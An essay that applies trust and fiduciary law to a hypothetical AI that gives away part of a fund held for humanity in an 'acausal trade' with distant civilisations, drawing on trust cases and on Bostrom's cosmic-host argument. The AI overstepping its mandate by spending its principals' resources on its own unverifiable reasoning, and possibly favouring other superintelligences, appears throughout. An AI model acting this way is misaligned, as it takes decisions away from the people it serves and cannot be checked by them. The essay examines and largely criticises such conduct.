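In *Cowan v Scargill* (1984), half of the ten trustees of the mineworkers' pension fund came from the miners' union, including its president, Arthur Scargill. The union trustees refused to approve an investment plan unless the fund stopped increasing its investments abroad, gradually sold those it had, and put no money into energy industries that competed with coal. The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, held that they had breached their duty. The purpose of the fund was to provide pensions, and the beneficiaries' best interests were normally their best financial interests. Trustees had to put aside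 their own political and moral views. Many beneficiaries were retired or widowed, and any benefit to them from a healthier coal industry was too speculative and remote.

Megarry allowed for a rare exception. If all the beneficiaries were adults with strict moral views, for example against alcohol and tobacco, they might not consider more money from those sources a benefit. This exception is almost useless to a fund that serves everyone, because people disagree about what they owe to distant strangers and some of the beneficiaries are children.

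He also remarked that trustees may have to act "dishonourably (though not illegally)" for their beneficiaries. He was referring to the 1950 case in which trustees felt honour-bound to sell to one buyer, although they had signed nothing and someone else had offered more. They had a duty to explore the better offer. An AI might similarly feel honour-bound to a civilisation that it believes has already done its part. Megarry's remark suggests that this sense of honour would not entitle the AI to spend other people's resources, though those people may decide to act honourably themselves.

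Charities have more freedom, because they exist to advance a purpose. In *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022), the trustees of two charities with environmental purposes wanted to avoid investments that did not fit the goals of the Paris climate agreement, which could have ruled out more than half of publicly traded companies. Mr Justice Michael Green approved the policy. He held that trustees who reasonably believe an investment conflicts with their charity's purposes may exclude it, after weighing how serious the conflict is against the likely financial cost. But they should be careful about deciding on purely moral grounds, because a charity's supporters and beneficiaries may legitimately disagree.

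A fund for humanity could use this reasoning to avoid investing in something that harms people, but the reasoning gives much less support to the AI's trade. The charities declined to earn money in ways that worked against their purposes, whereas the AI gives away resources that could have served the fund's purpose directly. The AI would have a stronger case if the founders had also directed the fund to relieve suffering wherever it occurs. Helping distant beings would then be one of the fund's purposes, and the AI would not need to guess how much people care about strangers.

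### Whether it is wrong to serve only humans

A deeper objection is to building an AI that is loyal only to humans. Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that this may be both unwise and morally objectionable. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more powerful beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilisations, superintelligent AIs, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods.

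The host could influence places it cannot reach, much as civilisations trade by prediction. Its members could also coordinate by predicting one another, so they may have developed something like shared norms. Bostrom argues that we would have prudential reasons to respect such norms, because the host's response could affect things we care about.

Bostrom also offers moral reasons. If the other passengers in a sleeping compartment want the window open, you may have a reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it. And if there are objective moral truths, it would be surprising if humans were better at finding them than beings who surpass us in almost every other kind of knowledge. So we should want any superintelligence we build to be a "good cosmic citizen". It could keep some resources for its own purposes, but we would not be entitled to decide the size of that share.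 He mentions possible rules such as one vote per civilisation or one vote per joule of free energy.

Humans might lose little of what they value by sharing. Bostrom observes that we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred, which suggests that most of what we value needs only a modest part of the universe.

A lawyer could accept much of this and still object to the AI's trade. Loyalty to beneficiaries has never allowed a trustee to wrong other people. A trustee may not poison a neighbour's river to make a family's farm more profitable, and an agent has to follow only lawful instructions. An AI can likewise refuse to harm distant beings without giving them what belongs to humans. Most of Bostrom's everyday examples involve this kind of restraint. The passenger leaves the window open and the guest follows the house rules, but neither gives away someone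 else's property.

Bostrom could answer that some of the resources may not rightfully be ours. If cosmic norms let each civilisation keep only a certain portion, passing on the rest would be like paying a tax, which trustees do without being disloyal. But a tax has a known rate, and people can challenge the bill in court. The AI would have to work out what is owed from a theory about beings it has never observed. If those beings are mostly superintelligent AIs, we should be suspicious if it concludes that they deserve a share, just as we would be of a trustee who concluded that trustees in general deserve more.

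*Pernicious Loyalty* points out that broad discretion is hard to monitor and tempts fiduciaries to exploit it. That danger would be very large if an AI could decide when the host's claims outweighed those of humans. Bostrom considers the extreme case of an AI so devoted to the host that it would shut itself down if it thought the host wanted this. An AI that devoted might be just as willing to give up things that humans need.

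Humans may still owe something to distant beings. An agent's duties to a principal do not settle what the principal ought to do, and a good adviser sometimes tells a client to be more generous. Bostrom's advice is mainly for people deciding what sort of AI to build, who can choose an AI with wider loyalties or write a share for outsiders into the fund's charter. The AI that holds the 100 units for humans should tell them if it thinks they are being selfish, but leave the decision to them.

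Bostrom suggests that we could keep resources available for moral purposes until we know more about what the host thinks. He cautions that cosmic norms might also require something of us now, and that waiting works only if later generations are willing to follow them. An AI that shares this worry can raise it with people now and explain why it thinks they should not wait.

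## Prudence when the return can never be checked

An AI can be loyal and still careless. The AI that compared an expected return of 15 with hospitals worth 10 was trying only to help humans, but it may have had no good reason to expect 15. Lawyers assess such carelessness under the duty of prudence, which American courts developed in cases about trustees whose investments had lost money.

### How the standard developed

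In the 1820s, trustees under the will of a man named McLean held $50,000. His widow would receive the income for life, and Harvard College and the Massachusetts General Hospital would get the capital after her death. The will let the trustees lend the money or buy "safe and productive stock", and they chose shares in manufacturing and insurance companies. Shares in one manufacturer rose 20 per cent in under two years, but the fund later lost value, and the college and the hospital asked the trustees to make up the difference.

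The Massachusetts court refused in 1830. In *Harvard College & Massachusetts General Hospital v. Amory*, Justice Putnam reasoned that no investment is safe, because a government's credit can collapse in a war, a bank's borrowers can go bankrupt, and land can turn out to belong to someone else. "Do what you will," he wrote, "the capital is at hazard." Trustees must act faithfully and observe how prudent people look after their own long-term savings, considering both the probable income and the probable safety of the capital. They must not speculate, so McLean's trustees could not have bought lottery tickets even if he had made his fortune in lotteries.

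Some states later drew up lists of approved investments. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994 rejected that approach, and *The Prudent Investor Rule and Market Risk* reports that every American state now applies the modern rule to trusts. No type of investment is now imprudent in itself, according to the uniform act and its official commentary, which are reprinted in the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995). Opinions about which types suit trusts have also changed. Lawyers once thought long-term bonds were ideal, until they discovered how much damage inflation could do.

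Courts instead look at the fund as a whole and ask whether its risks suit the beneficiaries. A trust that supports an elderly widow of modest means should take less risk than one building up a fortune for a rich young heir. Trustees must normally diversify, and they must make a reasonable effort to verify the facts that matter. In a Californian case that the commentary cites, trustees had to pay for the losses after they lent money against undeveloped land without having it valued and accepted an unaudited financial statement.

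A court judges a trustee's prudence by the facts at the time of the decision. According to the commentary, "trustees are not insurers", so a careful decision that turns out badly is not a breach.

### The bank that kept its Kodak shares

Rodney Janes, a businessman and former New York state senator, died in May 1973, leaving a share portfolio worth $2.5 million, about 71 per cent of it in Eastman Kodak. According to the New York Court of Appeals' *Estate of Janes, Matter of* (1997), a bank managed the estate together with his widow, Cynthia, who was 72 and had never had a job. The bank's officers discussed the shares with her only once, that September. She agreed to sell some of them to raise cash, and the officers told her that the bank would keep the rest, but nobody discussed whether keeping them was wise.

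Kodak shares then traded at about $139. They fell to $109 by the end of the year, $63 a year later, and about $47 by February 1980, when the bank first filed its accounts. The bank argued that keeping shares in a leading company that analysts admired could not be imprudent. The New York Appellate Division (1996) held it liable for failing to diversify and for "inattentiveness, inaction, and lack of disclosure", and the Court of Appeals agreed.

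The courts found that the bank should have sold by 9 August 1973, when the price was still high. The bank was therefore imprudent regardless of the later crash, which only determined how much it owed. The trial judge ordered it to pay $6,080,269, based on what the money would have earned in the bank's own diversified fund. The higher courts reduced this to $4,065,029 because they counted only the lost capital plus interest, not the profits the estate had missed. In *In re Hunter*, a trial court likewise held that a trustee who had kept a concentration of Kodak shares for more than 20 years should have sold at least 95 per cent of them by July 1987.

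### The AI's calculation

The AI's case for giving up the 10 units depends on four numbers. The cost, *c*, is 10. Let *v* be what humans would gain, by their own values, if the distant civilisations reciprocated. Let *d* be the increase in the probability of reciprocation, given that the AI chooses to trade. Finally, let *q* be the AI's credence, or degree of confidence, that this kind of reasoning is sound. If it is unsound, the choice to trade brings humans nothing. The expected gain is then:

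*q* × *d* × *v* − *c*

Suppose *v* is 60 and *d* is 0.5. If *q* is 0.5, the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.5 × 60 − 10 = +5. If *q* is 0.2, it is 6 − 10 = −4. Two AIs could agree about everything that the civilisations are likely to do and still reach opposite decisions, because they disagree about philosophy. The trade breaks even when *q* is one third. It is just as sensitive to *d*:

| | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.9 |
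|---|---|---|---|
| ***d* = 0.5** | −4 | +5 | +17 |
| ***d* = 0.25** | −7 | −2.5 | +3.5 |
| ***d* = 0.05** | −9.4 | −8.5 | −7.3 |

In all nine cases, people on Earth would see 10 units leave and nothing come back, so a good trade and a terrible one would both look like a total loss.

The AI could also easily overestimate *q*, because three assumptions must all be true. The universe must be large enough to contain suitable civilisations, evidential reasoning must be a sound guide to action, and it must apply to agents as different as these. If the AI gives each assumption a 70 per cent chance, and they are independent, *q* is only about 0.34 and the expected gain falls to about 0.3 of a unit.

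### Whether *q* is a probability

We can check a forecaster who gives a 50 per cent chance of rain on each of a hundred days by counting the wet days, but no such count can check a probability that evidential decision theory is true. A survey of philosophers could supply a value for *q*, though it would measure only what they believe. In the 2014 survey that Oesterheld reports, about 40 per cent of the philosophers who took a side on Newcomb's problem gave the evidential answer. Setting *q* at 0.4 would make the AI's trade worth +2, but specialists were less likely to give that answer.

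Some philosophers would treat *q* like any other probability. Nguyen and Aldred summarise a 2021 argument by MacAskill and colleagues, called the evidentialist's wager. It holds that someone unsure which decision theory is right should weigh each theory's recommendation by their confidence in the theory and by how much is at stake if it is right. Far more is at stake under evidential decision theory, because it treats one choice as evidence about the choices of a great many other agents. So even someone with little confidence in the theory should usually follow it. If *v* were 10,000, for example, an AI with a *q* of only 0.01 would expect to gain 40 units.

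This resembles Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger gets your wallet by promising a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the money. Nguyen and Aldred say they would also be uncomfortable betting on a philosophical view they found absurd. But they argue that evidential reasoning isn't absurd, and that nobody should be confident enough in causal decision theory to make *q* tiny.

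That may be right, but the wager has another weakness. Causal and evidential theorists can agree on every fact about a case and still disagree about how to score the options. Averaging their scores assumes that a unit of gain means the same thing in both theories, which is disputable. A trustee should be particularly wary when the argument depends mainly on a very large *v*, since Putnam would not have accepted a big prize as a reason for McLean's trustees to buy a lottery ticket.

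### How much one decision reveals about others

The value of *d* depends on how other minds behave and is hard to estimate. Finnveden asks how much evidence his own decisions give about people with different values, compared with people who share his. The argument for cooperating is much the same whatever one's values are, which suggests that his decisions are similar evidence about both groups. But they may be the strongest evidence about people who closely resemble him, and shared values may be part of that resemblance. He is quite uncertain, but feels overall that his decisions give at least 10 per cent as much evidence about people with other values as about people who share his.

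Finnveden's figure is a ratio, so it cannot be used directly as *d*. If the AI's choice raises the chance that a like-minded agent cooperates by 50 percentage points, then at 10 per cent of that strength it raises the chance for an agent with other values by 5 points. This is the bottom row of the table, where the trade makes a loss however sound the reasoning is. Finnveden was also thinking mainly of values that some humans hold, and he expects weaker correlations with aliens.

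A small *d* can still be enough if there are many civilisations, because *v* is then larger. Nguyen and Aldred borrow an illustration from Oesterheld, in which you draw balls from a box of a million. If each ball you draw has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, you can be confident that the box contains quite a few blue balls. In conversation with them, Oesterheld estimated that acting on this kind of cooperation is as good for his values as multiplying his resources by 1.5 to 5. The AI's figures are similar, since 10 units bring an expected 30 if the reasoning is sound.

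DiGiovanni is more sceptical. He suspects that agents correlate mainly with those who share their values, and he doubts that this kind of cooperation should guide action, at least for humans and early AIs and probably for advanced superintelligences too. He later wrote that his scepticism "basically holds up", with some disclaimers.

Jim Buhler's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023) explains why the correlation might be so selective. Your decision is evidence about someone else's only if you both accept evidential reasoning, process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. Buhler gives the example of Alice, who has just eaten lunch. Her decision is much more likely to match her own before lunch than that of a random believer in cooperation elsewhere in the universe. Agents who match her this closely probably have a similar origin, which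 will also have shaped their values. A few may have different values, but she has no practical way to find out what they are, so she wouldn't know how to help them. Buhler has since said that the piece may not reflect his current views and that DiGiovanni makes the case better.

It is also unclear which decision the other agents are supposed to share. A distant AI will not be choosing between hospitals and our project. Nguyen and Aldred suggest that the agents share a general commitment to help everyone who cooperates in this way, which very different agents could all make. A commenter on their piece replies that when an agent later gives up something valuable, this may be evidence only about others in that later situation, not about who made the general commitment. If so, the AI would need a separate estimate of *d* for each trade.

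### Verifying a philosophical judgement

The AI can check prices, review the evidence for a large universe and ask other experts to look for mistakes in its reasoning. However, DiGiovanni argues that some judgements needed for acausal trade cannot be objectively verified, such as which decision theory to use and what makes a belief rational when evidence runs out, and that these judgements determine what would count as a catastrophic mistake.

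He imagines two copies of a highly capable AI that shares human values. One estimates a 0.213 probability that certain distant superintelligences make decisions the way it does. When the other asks why it trusts the principles behind that number, the first says they have worked well before. But they worked on problems where it could compare its forecasts with what happened. Nobody can test whether that success is a reason to trust them here. Asking a wiser AI wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would first have to decide what counts as wiser.

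A prudent buyer who cannot check a fact central to a deal usually walks away or pays much less. A trustee who is offered a gold mine that nobody may survey has not met the standard merely by asking for a survey. Likewise, an AI does not fulfil its duty just by checking everything it can, even though the Act demands only a reasonable effort to verify facts.

In *Gilmour v Coats* (1949), the House of Lords considered a gift to a priory of cloistered nuns, who believed that their prayers helped people everywhere. It held that the gift was not charitable because nobody could prove to a court that the prayers benefited the public, so it did not have to decide whether prayer works. The case concerned charitable status, not prudence, but it suggests how a court might react to a company that defended the loss of 10 units by describing benefits in another part of the universe.

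### Many partners, one theory

The AI might try to reduce the risk by diversifying. The commentary in the Maine Legislature's text explains why this works for shares. During the Arab oil embargo of 1973, international oil companies lost value while domestic oil and coal companies gained, so an investor who owned all of them could offset some of the losses. An investor who owned only international oil companies had taken an extra risk without being paid for it, because the market pays investors only for risks they cannot avoid by diversifying.

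Dividing the 10 units among projects that ten civilisations value protects the AI if one of those civilisations doesn't exist or wants something else. It doesn't protect the AI against an error in the theory, because all ten projects depend on the same *q*, just as shares in ten oil companies all depend on the price of oil. Spreading the units more widely reduces only the risks that the projects don't share. A commenter on Nguyen and Aldred's *ECL potential objections and FAQ* makes a similar point, that correlated agents will tend to be biased in the same directions.

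The only way to limit a risk like this is to limit how much of the fund depends on it. The formula alone sets no such limit. If every 10 units bring an expected gain of 5, an AI that maximises expected value will spend all 100 for an expected gain of 50, even though, by its own estimate, there is a 50 per cent chance that it will have given away the whole fund and received nothing in return.

Few prudent trustees would accept that. The Act tells them to consider what other resources the beneficiaries have and whether they will need ready money. Humanity may have nothing else to fall back on, which makes it more like the widow than the young heir. Even a successful trade would not help in a famine, since people cannot spend what happens in another part of the universe. (Whether such a return counts as payment at all is a separate matter.)

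A trade with no resale value and a disputed chance of any return justifies a cap much lower than ten units, perhaps a fraction of a unit. Ten units is a much smaller share than the 71 per cent in Janes's estate, and trustees often put a tenth of a fund into something risky, but the bank could have sold the Kodak shares on any working day until early 1980, when they still fetched about a third of their 1973 price. The cap should also cover all such trades together, because an AI that spent one unit a year would use up the fund in a century if nobody replenished it.

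### When good deliberation is enough

Courts judge trustees by how they decide and not by results, which raises the question of whether prudence demands only a careful process. The leading English authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Futter and another v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2013), which the court heard together with *Pitt v Holt*. Mrs Pitt managed the affairs of her husband, who lacked mental capacity. On professional advice, she put his injury compensation into a trust for his care and, as ICLR's *Pitt and another v Holt and another* (2013) records, failed to consider inheritance tax. In *Futter*, trustees had also acted on wrong tax advice.

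Both asked the court to undo what they had done, on the ground that they had not deliberated properly. The judges refused to do so on that ground. The UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* explains that inadequate deliberation matters only if it is serious enough to be a breach of fiduciary duty. Trustees who rely on apparently competent advisers do not commit a breach just because the advice was wrong. (Mrs Pitt still won, because the court set her trust aside for mistake.)

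The company that holds the 100 units would have a weaker case for relying on its AI as a competent adviser than Mrs Pitt had for relying on hers. She had no reason to suspect that her advisers had overlooked a tax, whereas the company could find out in an afternoon that most specialists reject the AI's reasoning. It would have to hear from some of them before claiming to have deliberated properly. The Act requires trustees with special skills to use them, so an AI with expert knowledge of decision theory should also explain the best case against the trade as carefully as the case for it.

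The Act also reversed the old rule against delegating investment decisions, so a trustee may now delegate them if a prudent trustee would. The trustee must choose the agent carefully, set the terms and periodically review what the agent has done. A legislature could extend this to delegation to AI systems. But the company would find it hard to review an AI that trades with distant civilisations, because a good record and a bad one would look the same.

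Process is a weaker safeguard here than it is for ordinary investments. In theory, courts ignore how an investment turned out, but in practice people usually complain only after a bad result. If Kodak shares had tripled, probably nobody would have examined how the bank came to keep them. Acausal trade always produces a visible loss, even when the decision was excellent, so the loss can't be used to decide which trades to investigate. The company would need independent reviewers to examine every proposal before the resources leave, and a written record of the values of *q* and *d* it relied on, so that it couldn't choose numbers afterwards to make the trade look sensible.

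A court might let the trade stand even if it found that the company had deliberated badly. In a recent Privy Council case, a trustee had moved about 98 per cent of a trust's assets into new trusts that excluded one of the beneficiaries, Ashley. The judges found that the trustee had not deliberated adequately, but they left the transfers in place because the trustee would have made the same decision anyway. An AI firmly convinced of evidential decision theory would probably also have made the same decision anyway.

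Prudence therefore seems to allow some acausal trades, but it requires more than a careful process. The stake must also be small enough to reflect how little anyone can check. A tenth of humanity's resources is too much on the evidence now available, even if the AI sincerely calculates a gain of 5.

### The risk of refusing

A defender of the trade could use Putnam's remark against this conclusion. If the capital is at hazard whatever one does, keeping the 10 units is a gamble too, and Janes's bank was faulted for doing nothing. If the AI's numbers are right, refusing leaves humans 5 units worse off in expectation. On evidential reasoning, a refusal is also evidence that similar agents elsewhere are refusing to help humans.

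Nguyen and Aldred also argue that ignoring distant civilisations doesn't avoid the problem of unpredictable effects. Some people worry that our choices might be correlated with strange events far away, which could be very good or very bad. If so, the same is true of a decision to build hospitals.

These points show that refusing needs a reason, but the company has several. The unknown effects favour neither trading nor refusing, so they do not cancel the known benefit of a hospital unless there is some reason to think they would reverse it. Refusing also keeps the 10 units available for a later trade if decision theorists come to agree on evidential reasoning. An AI that trades today cannot recover the units if they agree to reject it.

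The damages in *Janes* also suggest that courts treat a missed gain less severely than a loss of capital. The bank had to restore what the estate lost, but not the extra profit the estate would have made in a better investment. That rule sets damages after a breach, so it doesn't prove that missed gains are unimportant. But it fits a trustee's usual priorities, since people who depend on a fund tend to suffer more from losing part of it than from missing out on growth.

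Refusal could still be imprudent. Suppose the fund grew to 10,000 units, ordinary projects had nearly run out, and independent specialists broadly agreed that *q* and *d* were high. A trustee who then rejected a trade of 1 unit because it sounded ridiculous would be making the same mistake as the bank, which kept its Kodak shares without properly considering the alternative. The company should consider the AI's proposal seriously, record why it is refusing, and reconsider when the arguments change.

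## Trustees who part with the property: sale, gift and recovery

If the company was careless or disloyal in letting the AI give up the 10 units, the people it serves may be able to recover them, depending on who received them and on what terms. A trustee can breach a trust and still pass good title, making the recipient the full owner, much as Sam could disobey Rachael and still bind her to pay for the batteries.

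### Why a buyer can keep trust property

Trust law splits ownership between the trustee and the beneficiaries. If a painting is held in trust, the trustee has the legal title, while the beneficiaries have an equitable interest, a right to have the trustee use the painting for their benefit. Under section 815 of the Uniform Trust Code, in the New Mexico Legislature's text, the trustee has all the powers over the painting that a competent owner would have, unless the terms of the trust limit them. Section 816 lists specific powers, such as selling property for cash or on credit and exchanging it for something else. The trustee's duties restrict how he may use these powers, but a buyer often can't tell whether he is complying with those duties.

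If a trustee properly sells a painting held on trust, the beneficiaries' interest moves from the painting to the money. If the sale is a breach of trust, they keep their interest in the painting against anyone who acquires it except a bona fide purchaser, who pays value without notice of the breach. In the UK Supreme Court's *Byers and others v Saudi National Bank* (2023), Lord Briggs uses the traditional nickname for this buyer, "equity's darling". The buyer and the beneficiaries may be equally innocent, but judges prefer the buyer because people need to be able to rely on the titles they buy. The beneficiaries can still sue the trustee.

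In the United States, section 1012 of the Uniform Trust Code, enacted in West Virginia as *Protection of person dealing with trustee* (West Virginia Legislature), protects a person who deals with a trustee in good faith and for value, without knowing that the trustee is exceeding or misusing a power. That person need not investigate the trustee's powers. But under section 104, people know a fact if the facts they already have give them reason to know it. A dealer would therefore be unlikely to be protected if the trustee asked them to pay in cash and not tell the family. English (2002), the Code's main drafter, notes in *The Uniform Trust Code (2000)* that common law and equity supplement the Code, so much of the older law remains in place.

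### A painting worth 100

Suppose a trustee has power to sell a painting worth 100. He sells it for 60 without bothering to have it valued, and puts the 60 into the fund.

A buyer without notice keeps the painting, and the trustee owes the fund the missing 40. The buyer need not have paid full price, although a very low price may be a warning that something is wrong.

If the buyer knew about the breach, the beneficiaries can reclaim the painting. They cannot keep the 60 as well, because they must choose between the original property and what the trustee received for it. If the buyer has destroyed the painting, he owes compensation.

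Suppose the trustee gives the painting to his cousin. Because she paid nothing for it, she must return it even if she didn't know it belonged to a trust. If she destroyed it before learning of the breach, she owes nothing and the trustee owes 100. If she destroyed it afterwards, they are both liable.

| Recipient | Claim against the recipient | Claim against the trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer without notice | None | 40 |
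| Buyer with notice who still has the painting | The painting, if the fund returns the 60 | Any remaining loss |
| Buyer with notice who has destroyed it | 40 | 40, but the fund recovers only once |
| Cousin who still has the painting | The painting | Any remaining loss |
| Cousin who destroyed it before learning of the breach | None | 100 |
| Cousin who destroyed it after learning of the breach | 100 | 100, but the fund recovers only once |

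Once a bona fide purchaser has the painting, the beneficiaries' interest in it normally ends for good. The purchaser can keep it even if he learns of the breach of trust a week later. If he gives it to a friend who knew of the breach, the friend can keep it too. The main exception is that if the trustee who sold the painting gets it back, he holds it on trust again, since otherwise he could profit from his own breach.

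The trustee may owe more than 40. Under section 1002, reproduced in the West Virginia Legislature's *Damages for breach of trust*, he must pay the greater of the amount needed to restore the fund to where it would have been without the breach and the profit he made from the breach. If the buyer had secretly paid him 50 for the bargain, he would owe 50.

Prices may also change before trial. New York Business Divorce's *Rothko Damages Awarded for General Partners Undervalued Buyout of Limited Partners Interest* (2011) explains that a fiduciary who sells too cheaply normally owes the difference between the price he received and the price he should have received. If he had a serious conflict of interest, New York courts may instead use the property's value at trial. If our painting had risen to 150 by then, a merely careless trustee would still owe 40, but one who had sold it to his own gallery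 could owe 90.

The exception comes from litigation over the estate of the painter Mark Rothko, whose executors had sold or consigned 798 of his paintings to the Marlborough galleries. According to the National Gallery of Art's *Estate of the Artist*, a New York court cancelled the contract in 1975, dismissed the executors and ordered Marlborough to return the 658 paintings that had not gone to bona fide purchasers. Two executors and the galleries were jointly liable for $9,252,000 in damages and fines, most of it based on the paintings' market value.

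The bank that kept the Kodak shares escaped this harsher measure. A later New York court decision quotes the explanation that the bank had only been negligent, whereas the Rothko case involved "deliberate self-dealing and faithless transfers". The company with the 100 units might face the harsher measure if it had sold the fund the computing time for the AI's project.

### Following, tracing and knowing receipt

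Following trust property means pursuing the same painting from one person to the next, while tracing means identifying what someone obtained in exchange for it. If the trustee uses the 60 to buy shares that rise to 90, the beneficiaries can claim the shares. If he bought the shares with the 60 and 30 of his own money, the beneficiaries can claim two thirds of them. If he spent the 60 on a holiday, the beneficiaries have nothing left to trace.

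Snyder, the grocer who sold a store to his friend's family trust, relied on this last point on appeal. The trial judge had imposed a constructive trust on $285,000 of the sale proceeds, which would have made him hold that money for the family. Snyder argued that nobody had shown that any identifiable proceeds remained, and the court treated this as decisive in the judgment that CALI reprints.

A recipient who no longer has the property may still have to pay for it. Under the English doctrine of knowing receipt, people who receive trust property and know of the breach of trust must look after the property and restore it. If they sell it, use it up or destroy it, they are personally liable.

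*Byers* tested the limits of this doctrine. Maan Al-Sanea held shares in five Saudi companies on trust for Saad Investments, a Cayman Islands company. In September 2009, about two days before a court ordered Saad to be wound up, he transferred the shares to Samba, a Saudi bank, to pay his own debts. Samba knew he held them on trust, and a reasonable bank would have recognised the breach or made enquiries that revealed it. But Saudi law does not split ownership into legal and equitable parts, so registering the shares in Samba's name made the bank their sole owner. Saad's liquidators argued that Samba was liable anyway because it knew what Al-Sanea was doing.

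The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, because Saad's interest in the shares had ended by the time Samba received them. Lord Briggs reasoned that a person who owns something outright cannot also have a duty to restore it to someone else. Lord Burrows compared knowing receipt to the tort of conversion, which is interference with another person's property. The other three judges did not decide which explanation is better.

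The liquidators' lawyer warned that this would be a money launderer's charter, because dishonest trustees could send assets through countries with similar rules. The judges replied that anyone who dishonestly helps a trustee commit a breach is liable even if they receive no property. Purewal, in *Proprietary Interests and Knowing Receipt*, welcomes the decision for clarifying the basis of these claims. The result was generous to Samba, which kept shares it knew belonged in fairness to someone else. But a rule based only on conscience would have made titles less predictable, since judges disagree about what conscience requires.

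For the 10 units, *Byers* means that even a civilisation that foresaw every detail of the AI's breach would not be liable for knowing receipt unless it had received something that still belonged to the fund.

### Using a power for its proper purpose

A trustee can also misuse a power while staying within its wording. In *Vatcher v Paull* (1915), Lord Parker described this as using a power for a purpose "beyond the scope of or not justified by the instrument creating the power". Lawyers used to call it fraud on a power, but a trustee can do it honestly. For example, a trustee with power to give money to "any" of a man's children may not give it all to one daughter on the understanding that she will pass half to the trustee's favourite charity.

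The leading modern case is the Privy Council's *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong* (2022). The brothers YC Wang and YT Wang had built the Formosa Plastics Group into one of Taiwan's largest businesses. They had 17 children between them and believed strongly in giving back to society. On 10 May 2001, at their direction, companies in Bermuda set up two trusts to hold some of their shares.

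The Global Resource Trust was for the brothers' children and later descendants, and soon held shares worth about $90 million. The Wang Family Trust, despite its name, gave the family nothing. Its purposes were to keep the business strong, support the founders' charities and improve "the standard of living for mankind". It held shares worth about $567 million.

The deed of the descendants' trust let the trustee add or exclude "any person or class or description of persons" as a beneficiary, and described its discretion as "absolute and unfettered". In 2005 the founders decided to keep large shareholdings that their children would eventually inherit, so they no longer saw a need for a separate trust to benefit the children and give them an interest in the company's success. The trustee's board, which included four of the children, agreed. That September the trustee added the trustee of the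 Wang Family Trust as a beneficiary, excluded every descendant, transferred all the assets and ended the trust. It did not ask a court to approve the decision, although the Privy Council later called it momentous.

Winston Wong, YC Wang's eldest son, sued in 2018. The trial judge in Bermuda found the transfer void, the Court of Appeal disagreed, and the Privy Council restored the judge's decision. By the time the case reached the Court of Appeal, the shares were worth about $560 million.

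The Privy Council accepted that the trustee had stayed within the words of the deed, since "any person" could include the trustee of another trust. But the wide wording did not settle what the power was for. The deed named only the founders' descendants as beneficiaries and set out in detail how to divide whatever remained among them after 100 years. On the same day, the founders had put a much larger fortune into a separate trust for public purposes. The judges concluded that the power to add and exclude beneficiaries was meant to further the interests of one or more of the existing ones. The trustee could have added a descendant's husband or stepchild, or a charity to which a descendant owed a moral obligation, but it could not replace the whole family with a cause.

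The founders' support for the transfer made no difference. Trustees may consider a founder's later wishes when they decide how to use a power, but those wishes cannot change the power's original purpose. The judges also refused to rule that trustees can never have a power to change everything. Some trusts do give them one, and a court has to read each deed in its context.

The case is uncomfortably close to the AI's trade. The board acted openly and for a generous cause, but it took everything from the trust's beneficiaries. Suppose the charter of the fund for humanity lets the company support "any project". Support for a distant civilisation's project might fall within those words, but a court would still ask what the power was for and what the company was trying to achieve. If the company wanted a larger return for humans, it had the right kind of purpose, even if its judgement was poor.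 If it thought that distant beings deserved the resources more, it did what the Wang trustee did, and the founders could not cure this by announcing later that they now agreed.

### Whether an acausal trade is a sale or a gift

The company will want to call the trade a sale, because trustees normally have the power to sell or exchange property but may make gifts only to the people or purposes that the trust allows. A buyer can also get better protection than the recipient of a gift. If the company had to make good the loss, it would want credit for what humans received, just as the trustee who sold the painting got credit for the 60 in the fund.

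One way to recognise a sale is to look for something given in return. The return need not enter the fund. A trustee who hires a surgeon to operate on a beneficiary has bought something, even though the fund shrinks. Nor does anyone have to witness the return. If a trust pays a gardener to tend a grave in a country no relative will visit, the gardener's work is still real. Similarly, a distant civilisation that protects something humans value may have provided a real benefit, even if no human ever learns of it.

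Contract lawyers also look for a bargain. Under section 71 of the American Restatement of Contracts, the person making a promise must seek something in exchange for it, and the other party must give that thing in exchange for the promise. Trade by prediction comes close to this, since each side gives something up to obtain the other's help.

Acausal trade is hard to treat as a contract because the two sides have not communicated. In *Tinn v Hoffmann* (1873), an offer to sell 800 tons of iron crossed in the post with an offer to buy it on the same terms. Most of the judges thought the matching offers did not make a contract. A defender of acausal trade could answer that the iron merchants did not know about each other's letters, whereas good predictors take each other's intentions into account. That makes the trade more like a bargain, but correctly predicting that someone would accept an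 offer does not amount to their accepting it.

Cooperation by correlated decisions is further from a sale. Imagine two sisters who were brought up to be generous but have lost touch. Each gives a tenth of her income to strangers in her own city. One sister's giving is good evidence that the other gives too, and each may be glad that the other does, but neither has paid the other. Likewise, in Oesterheld's scheme, no one gives anything specifically in exchange for the AI's act.

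An evidential decision theorist may reply that this puts too much weight on exchange, since an expected return of 15 units is a reason to give up 10 however the law classifies the transfer. A causal decision theorist would regard the transfer as a gift and any benefit as a windfall that happened to accompany it.

A lawyer can avoid taking sides by asking what the fund was entitled to in return. A family that insures its house has bought a right to be paid if there is a fire, even if there never is one. A lottery ticket also gives its owner a claim if the number comes up. The AI acquires no such right, and the civilisation breaks no promise to anyone on Earth if it does nothing. The fund has given up 10 units in the hope that others will be generous, as people do when they make gifts.

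Courts would therefore almost certainly treat both kinds of acausal trade as gifts. A gift can be an excellent idea, but the company would need a power to make one, and it would get no credit for the 15 units it says humans received. In the painting example, anyone can find the 60 in the fund's accounts, but here the company would be asking a court to reduce its debt because of an event that nobody can observe.

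### No one to sue and nothing to trace

Treating the trade as a gift helps humanity in principle, because even an innocent recipient has to return a gift of trust property, but the civilisation has nothing to return. The cousin still has the painting and is within reach of a court. The civilisation has neither the 10 units nor anything bought with them, because the company turned them into electricity, computing time and perhaps some machines, all on Earth. The civilisation gained the existence here of something it values, which is not property it could hand back. A claim for knowing receipt fails for the same reason, and there is also no obvious way to serve court papers on a civilisation in another part of the universe.

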